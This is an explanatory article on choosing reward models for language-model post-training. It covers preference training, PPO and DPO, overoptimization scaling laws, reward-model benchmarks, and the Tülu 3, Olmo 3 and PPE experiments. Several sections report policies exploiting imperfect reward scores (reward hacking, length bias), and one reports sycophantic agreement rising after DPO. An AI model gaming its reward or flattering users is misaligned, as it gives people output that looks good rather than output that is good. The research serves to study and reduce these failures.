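# How post-training teams choose reward models when benchmarks are unreliable

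## What a reward model does and how it is scored

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use these scores in post-training, which turns a language model that can only continue a text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into stages. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers. Preference training then deals with tone, helpfulness and other qualities that are hard to define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic or coding.

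Reward models are used mostly in preference training. A team can download one of dozens of published models or train its own. Public rankings exist to help with the choice, but a highly ranked model often doesn't perform as well when used in training.

### From preference pairs to scores

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can compare two answers without much effort. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Reward models are therefore trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how these labels can come from human annotators, another language model, or votes on sites such as Reddit.

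To build the reward model, developers usually copy a language model, remove the part that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer with one output, the score. They then fit the scores to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

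Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Say the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the reward model in effect predicts that 82 labellers in 100 would choose the first answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that the data contain:

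$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the labeller chose the first answer, the loss is 0.20 and training hardly changes the scores. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is 1.70 and training changes both scores more.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 82%, so a raw score of 2.0 from one reward model can't be compared with a 2.0 from another. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy (the policy is the language model being trained). Scaling the scores does change the predicted probabilities, so doubling the gap in the example raises 82% to 95%, although the order of the two answers stays the same.

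### Three uses of the scores

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change, which is why *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) classes the method as extra computation at inference time, not as training. The method still shifts the distribution of answers that a user sees. This shift is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats. This is about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for a thousand, so each further nat takes far more samples than the last.

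Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The cycle then repeats with fresh answers from the changed policy. Developers also charge the policy for drift, and the full objective is

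$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, normally the SFT model from which training began, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. For a single answer the charge is $\beta$ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. If the policy has come to give an answer a log-probability of −40 where the reference gives it −50, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the answer loses half a point of reward.

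According to Rafailov and colleagues, this KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers like those in the reward model's training data, where the reward model is accurate. They add that without the penalty, the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert reports that most implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model in the loop. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same objective. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solve this for the score, and $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels whenever one compares two answers to the same prompt, so the expression can go straight into the Bradley-Terry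 loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

A reward model can still be used one step earlier, to label the preference pairs. In the original recipe people label them, but a team can instead sample several answers from its own policy, score them with the reward model, and mark a high-scoring answer as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. Any error in the scores then carries over into the labels.

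DPO takes less compute than PPO. Ivison and colleagues note that it doesn't require generating answers during training, which is slow, or training the additional "value" network that PPO needs to estimate future reward. It also needs no reward model if the pairs already have labels. But DPO learns from fixed answers, which may limit what the policy explores.

### Overoptimization

In each of these uses, the score is an imperfect proxy for quality. Overoptimization is the point in training after which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert's examples of the resulting output include repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but reaches a wildly wrong answer.

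Researchers had often seen the effect but rarely measured it, because measuring it takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell under both best-of-N and PPO.

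The curves were regular enough to fit. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N the peak lies at $d = a/2b$; past it, more selection does harm. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with N up to 1,000 and then tested it at N up to 60,000, so the test was a real prediction. More preference data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and larger proxies also reached better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

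Their results raise a problem for the common use of a KL penalty. In their runs, the penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also found that PPO moved much further in KL than best-of-N for a similar effect, so equal KL does not mean equal optimization pressure on the reward model.

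The labels in this experiment came from a gold model and contained no noise, whereas human labels contain plenty. Even so, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reused the set-up in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to study how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further movement brings no gain and risks overoptimization. Because of the logarithm, each extra nat of safe budget requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

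The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these results.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models using best-of-N with up to 405 answers. The standard Bradley-Terry model had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores, so a reward model's own scores are not evidence that it is good. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three baseline reward models performed about equally well in best-of-N, but two of them quickly degraded the policy when used in PPO. Both experiments rely on a gold model.

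### Accuracy benchmarks and leaderboards

An accuracy benchmark tests the reward model directly, without training a policy. The reward model scores each answer in a pair separately, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. Until 2024, developers mostly used leftover pairs from earlier preference datasets, where annotators disagree so often that accuracy tops out between 60 and 70%. For *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) instead looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as working code paired with a buggy version of the same code.

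RewardBench has four main sections: Chat (358 items), Chat Hard (456 items with trick questions and subtle differences), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431, on mathematics and code). A fifth, Prior Sets, collects older test data and counts half as much as each main section. The best model in the paper's table, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the main sections and 74.3 on Prior Sets, for a weighted average of 89.0. Among the main sections, only Chat Hard left much room for improvement.

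Malik and colleagues made the test harder in RewardBench 2. Its 1,865 prompts fall into six domains. In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one above all three, so guessing gives 25%. A model that scores the right answer higher in 80% of single comparisons would pass about half of these items if the three comparisons were independent.

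| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual error, even a small one deep in the text |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as the request warrants |
| Focus | 495 | It addresses the user's question and not a neighbouring one |
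| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several valid answers, such as a colour of the rainbow |

Ties has its own scoring. Every valid answer must score above every invalid one, and the margin between valid and invalid answers should exceed the spread among the valid ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" when both are valid would train the policy to prefer "red" for no good reason. The final score weights all domains equally, regardless of how many prompts they contain, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt.

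RewardBench took many of its prompts from tests that developers also run on finished policies. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from previously unreleased real conversations, and Malik and colleagues checked the set for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version.

A leaderboard turns such a test into a public ranking by running the same code on the same items for every entry and sorting the entries by a single score. *RewardBench* (2024), the launch post from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), ranked over 30 reward models, invited developers to submit more, and encouraged researchers to use the results in their training decisions. It also listed the link between a reward model's score and the quality of the trained policy as future work. Starling-RM-34B led at launch but soon fell to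 fifth in the paper's table, which was drawn from over 80 models.

A reward model's place on a leaderboard depends on how it scores a few thousand fixed answers, most of them written by other language models. A team needs to know how good its own policy will be after training against that reward model, on answers that change as the policy changes. The only way to find out is to complete a full training run and then apply the downstream evaluation suite, the team's set of tests for the trained policy. With PPO, each candidate reward model needs its own run, and usually several, because settings such as $\beta$ affect the outcome. The expense is apparent even in research on the question, where Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N but only 17 with PPO. They write that a good benchmark should spare teams the expense of full downstream experiments. Teams rely on benchmark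 scores for that reason, although the scores predict training results poorly.

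## Deciding whether to use a learned reward model at all

A team that distrusts reward-model leaderboards can try to train without a reward model. DPO needs only labelled pairs, and a program can supply the reward on tasks where it can check the answer. Tülu 3, a family of language models from Ai2, is a well-documented case of this decision because its developers published their failed experiments along with the models, data and code.

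*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the post-training of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight base model, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The team used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the improvement after SFT came from DPO, which raised the 8B model's average over twelve tests from 60.6 to 64.7. The last stage raised it to 65.1. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, DPO raised the win rate from 12.4% to 33.5%, but the safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 during the same stage. Preference training clearly mattered, so the team had good reason to ask whether PPO with a reward model would work better than DPO.

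### PPO against DPO in Tülu 3

Early in development the team compared several algorithms on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model has rated answers from a pool of other models. Every run began from the same SFT checkpoint, which averaged 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered the average to 55.2. Two PPO runs, with reward models trained on UltraFeedback, reached 54.5 and 55.5. Only length-normalised DPO beat the starting point, with a best result of 57.3. This variant divides each log-probability ratio by the length of the answer in tokens, $|y|$:

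$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Without dividing by length, a long answer can produce a large log-ratio just because it has more tokens to add up. The division also explains why the team could use a $\beta$ of 5, when 0.1 is usual. For a 500-token answer, a $\beta$ of 5 multiplies each unit of the undivided log-ratio by only 0.01.

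The winning score, from length-normalised DPO, is partly due to the number of settings the team tried. They tried six for that method, which scored from 46.8 to 57.3 with a median of about 55.5, and only two for PPO. The better PPO run scored about the same as the median length-normalised DPO run.

For a closer comparison, the team later trained a reward model on one of their DPO preference mixes and ran PPO against that reward model with the same prompts. Each PPO run lasted 300,000 episodes, where an episode is one answer that the policy writes and the reward model scores. The team tried $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, with and without a warm-up period in which the learning rate rises gradually. The best PPO runs scored slightly below DPO's average.

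PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (a node is a server, typically with eight GPUs), while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much computing. Most of the difference comes from generating new answers and running the extra models that PPO needs. The Tülu 3 team reduced DPO's computation further by calculating the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and storing them. PPO also needs a reward model to be trained first, and training the final 8B reward model took another nine hours on eight GPUs.

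Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model for this comparison once and did not try to improve it. They explain, citing Ivison and colleagues among others, that a reward model that does well on a benchmark does not necessarily do well in PPO. Testing reward models in PPO cost more than they wanted to spend, so they ran most of their preference-training experiments with DPO instead.

### What an untuned reward model can show

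The comparison cannot show that PPO is worse than DPO. A PPO result depends on both the algorithm and the reward model, and the closer comparison used only one reward model, so a better one might have put PPO ahead. The team had also put more work into DPO by then. It had chosen a variant and its hyperparameters through repeated trials, and it had judged preference data by training DPO policies on it. The data that work best for DPO aren't necessarily the best for training a reward model.

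The team's own argument is narrower and much stronger. They write that more tuning or a larger budget could well have raised PPO's score, but they call DPO the more economical choice, given limited resources and the difficulty of evaluating reward models. Repeating the whole sweep for one more reward model, with four values of $\beta$ and two warm-up settings, would require eight PPO runs. Together with training the reward model, these would take about 457 node-hours, enough for 114 DPO runs.

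Because DPO runs are cheaper than PPO runs, a team can test more mixes of preference data. The Tülu 3 team published results for 14 mixes, whose averages ranged from 60.5 to 62.3. With PPO, each mix would have needed a new reward model and at least one long run, so the team would probably have tested far fewer. As long as no benchmark can replace those runs, DPO has this advantage regardless of which algorithm is better.

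Compute can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same team used PPO for its verifiable rewards, where a program could check whether an answer was right. The final 8B run took 65 hours on eight GPUs, and the run at 405 billion parameters took 46 hours on 256 GPUs.

Two other experiments with learned scorers had discouraging results. In online DPO, the policy writes two answers to a prompt during training, a scorer picks the better one, and DPO learns from the new pair. The team trained a reward model as the scorer, first on 82,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a developer of open reward models, and then on mathematical pairs that included its own policy's answers. After 200,000 episodes on mathematics problems, the policy had gained little or nothing on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and had become worse on MATH, a set of competition problems.

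The other method was rejection sampling, in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or an LLM judge ranks them, and the team trains on the best. Lambert and colleagues found the gains too small for the compute required. They also found that publicly available models can struggle to pick the best answer, and that results were much better when the judge could also choose the original answer from the dataset. They didn't pursue either method far. The results are a reason for caution about the scorers they had, but only weak evidence about what a well-chosen reward model could do.

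### Choosing the judge that labels the data

DPO still needs labeled preference pairs, and Tülu 3's labels came from GPT-4o. For each prompt, the team collected answers from four models, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the answer with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and a random answer with a lower mean as the rejected one. It also added pairs in which one answer came from its own SFT model, and these on-policy data improved the trained policy's average score.

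To choose the judge, the team had five candidates label answers to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, trained a DPO policy on each set of labels, and ran the policies on the usual tests. The table shows the average score and the scores on AlpacaEval 2, IFEval (which checks whether answers follow exact instructions) and MMLU (a broad test of knowledge).

| Judge | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU |
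|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 | 60.4 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 | 59.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 | 59.9 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 21.4 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 | 58.2 | 64.3 |

The team chose its judge carefully, by comparing the policies that each candidate helped to produce, which is a more direct test than any benchmark. This was practical because each candidate needed only a DPO run on a small dataset. The team never tested the reward model this way.

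The outcome was nearly a tie. When the team trained its 8B SFT model with five different random seeds, the average score varied by 0.3 points. That was a different training stage, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the 0.1-point gap between first and second place is noise. The 0.7-point gap between first and last may be real. The choice of judge also mattered more on some benchmarks than the average shows. AlpacaEval 2 scores varied by 2.9 points and IFEval scores by 2.2, while MMLU scores hardly changed. Because the leading candidates were so close, the team chose GPT-4o for its ease of use, its lower price per request and the speed of its batch service.

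The five judges did almost equally well here, yet the team found strong judges vital for rejection sampling. This is probably because the comparisons differ in difficulty. Answers from four different models often vary widely in quality, so a moderately good judge can usually tell a better one from a worse one. In rejection sampling, the new answers all come from one policy and tend to be closer in quality. A judge that is good enough to label mixed pairs may therefore be too weak to rank a policy's own samples, which a reward model also has to do in PPO.

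### Verifiable rewards, and a smaller job for the reward model

In the last stage of Tülu 3, a program took the reward model's place. The PPO objective stayed the same, including the KL penalty, but the learned score $r(x,y)$ gave way to

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team used about 30,000 prompts. Half came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, where a program compares the final answer with the known one. The rest were instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a required number of paragraphs. The 8B model's scores rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval. The 70B model gained less and did not improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5.

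A team can also combine the two, using the verifier to reward correctness and the reward model to reward everything else. Lambert and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable rewards, at six values of $\beta$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. The verifiable rewards alone gave better GSM8K results. Adding the scores made the results noisier, especially the average over all tests, and the team rejected the idea. However, the experiment covers only one task, where the final number is enough to tell whether an answer is right and a learned score has little to add. It does not show whether the score would help on prompts that no program can check.

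The team still used a reward model to initialize PPO's value model, which estimates, partway through an answer, how much reward to expect by the end. PPO reinforces choices that turn out better than this estimate and discourages those that turn out worse. The team tried initializing the value model from a general reward model and from the DPO policy. The reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and higher averages, plausibly because it had already learned to turn a text into a single number. For the final runs, the team trained an 8B reward model on the same preference data as its best 8B DPO policy. To save computing, it used an 8B value model even with the 405B policy.

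Using a reward model of uncertain quality to initialize PPO's value model is much less risky than using it to score responses. PPO keeps training the value model on the verified rewards, so mistakes inherited from the reward model can fade. When a reward model supplies the reward, its mistakes become part of what the policy learns.

Replacing the reward model with a program did not end overoptimization. Even a verifier that judges every answer correctly may reward only a small part of what the team wants. At lower values of $\beta$, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K, above the final model's 87.6, but tended to do worse on other tests.

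The preference stage also affected how well reinforcement learning worked. Policies that started from an SFT checkpoint could earn the same verifiable rewards as those that started from a DPO checkpoint, but they moved further in KL to do so, and the stronger starting point usually gave better test results. Preference training is therefore still useful alongside verifiers, and a team still has to decide where its preferences will come from.

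### Open recipes since Tülu 3

Other open recipes have kept much of this structure, though the order varies. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes Ai2's OLMo 2 as following the Tülu 3 recipe of SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards. *Represented but misread* (2026), which traces how open models change during post-training, reports that Apertus 1.5 8B goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and then a final alignment stage.

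In its next generation, Ai2 also dropped the judge from preference labelling for some models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. No person or model compared the two. This method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either one.

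Ettinger and colleagues give a practical reason. The judge-based method used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 needs a varied pool of models to write the answers, but few reasoning models with open reasoning traces were available. They also had evidence that the rule worked. A 7B development checkpoint averaged 70.3 on a set of reasoning-oriented tests. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, but DPO with the same answers preferred over the weak ones raised it to 72.9.

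They then tested what DPO added to reinforcement learning. An SFT model's average score was 70.1 at the start, 71.9 after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 72.7 after DPO alone, and 74.1 after both. These are single runs. Neither experiment included pairs labelled by a reward model, so the results support using very simple labels but don't show that a good reward model would have done worse.

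For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, the team could draw on more models. It combined delta-learning pairs with pairs labelled by an LLM judge and found that both kinds helped. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that each set had 125,000 pairs and that, for the judged set, GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 open models.

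In the same work, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with the user when it shouldn't, more than doubled after DPO in Olmo 3 7B and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the delta-learning pairs alone. A rule that always prefers the larger model's answer avoids a scorer's errors, but it may introduce others by passing on some of that model's habits along with its skills.

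Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses programs to check responses wherever possible. They compare mathematical answers with a reference, run code against test cases, and check whether a response satisfies every stated constraint. For general chat, Qwen3 32B serves as an LLM judge and scores each answer from 0 to 1, comparing it with a reference answer where one exists. Chat makes up about a fifth of the 105,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning data and 29% of the 172,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's.

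On those prompts, the policy is still trained on a model's judgments. The judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions instead of a scalar reward model trained on preference pairs, and a team that takes this route has to choose the judge as carefully as it would choose a reward model.

Even the smaller job that Tülu 3 left to the reward model is gone. Olmo 3 uses a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has no value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean:

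$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If three of four answers pass a check worth one point, each of the three gets an advantage of +0.25 and the failed one gets −0.75. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, so the team filters out such groups. The team also removed the KL penalty from this stage to allow larger changes to the policy, and reports that this caused neither overoptimization nor unstable training. That differs from what happened with Tülu 3, although the algorithm, prompts and starting models had also changed.

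Compute had also become a weaker reason to avoid a reward model. A large part of the case for DPO in 2024 was that it avoided the compute needed to generate answers during training, but a team running reinforcement learning already uses that compute. For the 32B reasoning model, reinforcement learning used 20 nodes to generate answers and 8 for training. Adding a small reward model to this set-up would take comparatively little compute, because it scores an answer in a single pass, whereas Olmo 3's judge has 32 billion parameters and may write up to 2,048 tokens about an answer.

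At least one recent open recipe uses a scalar reward model in this way. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which all the rewards come from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Its developers preferred this to DPO because the rewards apply to the policy's current answers rather than to a fixed set of pairs. They used an existing open model and no new human labels to keep the stage reproducible and consistent with the rest of their open-data recipe. Some of their prompts come from HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset, but the training doesn't use its answers or labels.

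These are good reasons to use a reward model, and to use an open one, but they are not evidence that this reward model suits this policy. During training, the developers tracked the average length of answers and, every five steps, the reward on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark outside the training data. The rewards on those prompts can show whether the gains extend to new prompts, but they can't reveal overoptimization because they come from the reward model used in training.

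## Making a shortlist from benchmark scores

A team that decides to train against a published reward model can usually try only a few. Benchmark scores are easy to look up, so they are the natural place to start. They are much better for rejecting candidates than for ranking the rest.

A reward model that picks the correct answer about as often as a coin toss would gives a policy almost nothing to learn from. A high score is harder to interpret, because accuracy measures only how many pairs a reward model puts in the right order. Two reward models can each get 90% of the pairs right and fail on a different 10%. One may misjudge answers about obscure facts, while the other overrates long, confident answers, which a policy can easily learn to write. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score above zero would leave accuracy unchanged, but PPO would then push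 harder towards the highest-scoring answers.

### Nine reward models, nine policies

Benchmark developers rarely check their scores against trained policies, because they would have to pay for the training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this check in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), draws on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer.

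PPE has two parts. The human-preference part contains 16,038 of these votes, on answers from 20 leading models in more than 121 languages. The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts from five public tests that a program can grade: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (Python coding) and IFEval. Each prompt comes with 32 answers, all from the same language model, some right and some wrong. A reward model therefore has to find the good answers among one model's attempts, as it does in training.

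For the training experiment, Frick and colleagues chose nine general-purpose reward models that were popular, recent and high on RewardBench. The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from Chatbot Arena, with 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH, and none of those 1,000 appear in PPE. Each reward model then scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer it scored highest became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank, the same rank for all nine reward models, became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues then used DPO with identical settings to train one policy on each reward model's labels, so the nine policies differed, apart from noise, only because of the reward model.

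The team put these policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes. Voters saw the models' names only after voting. The table gives each policy's Arena score with its 95% interval, next to the reward model's accuracy on the two parts of PPE.

| Reward model | Arena score of the policy | Human-preference accuracy (%) | Correctness accuracy (%) |
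|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 66.6 | 69 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 64.6 | 62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | 62.1 | 60 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 59.1 | 64 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 60.6 | 61 |
| *None (the starting policy)* | 1178 (1168–1187) | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 62.4 | 61 |
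| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56.6 | 56 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | 61.0 | 63 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | 59.3 | 61 |

The best reward model raised the 8B policy by 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the starting policy, and brought it within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy. ArmoRM's gain is also uncertain, since its interval overlaps the starting policy's. All nine had scored well on RewardBench, so a team picking one of them at random would have had close to an even chance of getting no improvement.

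Larger reward models were not reliably better either. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and InternLM2's 7B version beat the 20B version by 31 points.

### Which scores predicted the votes

Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Frick and colleagues say this negative correlation emerged as reward models improved. They had selected the nine from near the top of RewardBench, and when scores are this similar, chance can determine the direction of a correlation. It is therefore safer to conclude that RewardBench had stopped separating good reward models from mediocre ones at the top of its range than that low scorers are preferable.

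Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores. For their benchmark as a whole, Frick and colleagues report a highest correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. On the correctness part, the average over all five tests predicted the scores reasonably well, and MATH was the most useful single test.

Some statistics that look more sophisticated did not help predict the quality of the trained policy. One compared the voters' ranking of the 20 language models in the vote data with the ranking implied by a reward model's scores. The agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with policy quality. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest of the nine reward models to the voters' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95, yet it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. Averaging over thousands of answers can hide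 many errors on individual ones, and those errors matter because DPO learns from individual pairs.

The human-preference scores are also unreliable, because voters evidently tend to prefer longer answers and a reward model can earn a respectable score partly by favouring length. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name and results suggest, favours longer answers. It agreed with 59.8% of the votes, a higher rate than three of the nine real reward models. When the voter had preferred the shorter answer, its accuracy was 6%. It scored only 46% on the correctness part.

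OffsetBias, one of the three that fell below this baseline, went on to produce the fourth-best policy. It also ranked second of the nine on correctness and scored highest on the coding test, at 74%. A team that filtered by human votes alone would have rejected it. Style doesn't seem to be the main reason the trained policies did well. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the Athene-70B policy lost seven points, but the order of the nine barely changed.

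Frick and colleagues then tested whether an average is the best summary of a reward model's accuracy. They measured accuracy in six overlapping categories of the vote data: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs of similar answers. Because some categories are harder than others, they rescaled the scores in each to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across reward models. They then summarised each reward model by its best category, its worst, or something in between. The closer the summary was to the worst category, the better it predicted the votes, with the correlation for accuracy peaking at 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain in which the reward model is weak.

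Nemotron-4-340B and OffsetBias, for example, have nearly identical overall accuracies on the votes, at 59.3% and 59.1%. Nemotron's accuracy varies more, from 61.9% on instruction following to 57.7% on similar answers, while OffsetBias stays between 58.6% and 60.2%. The policy trained with OffsetBias finished 28 points higher than the one trained with Nemotron.

### Limits of the PPE result

With only nine reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category, so some would correlate well by chance. The outcomes are imprecise too, since each Arena score has an interval of about ±10 points and the scores span only 44 points.

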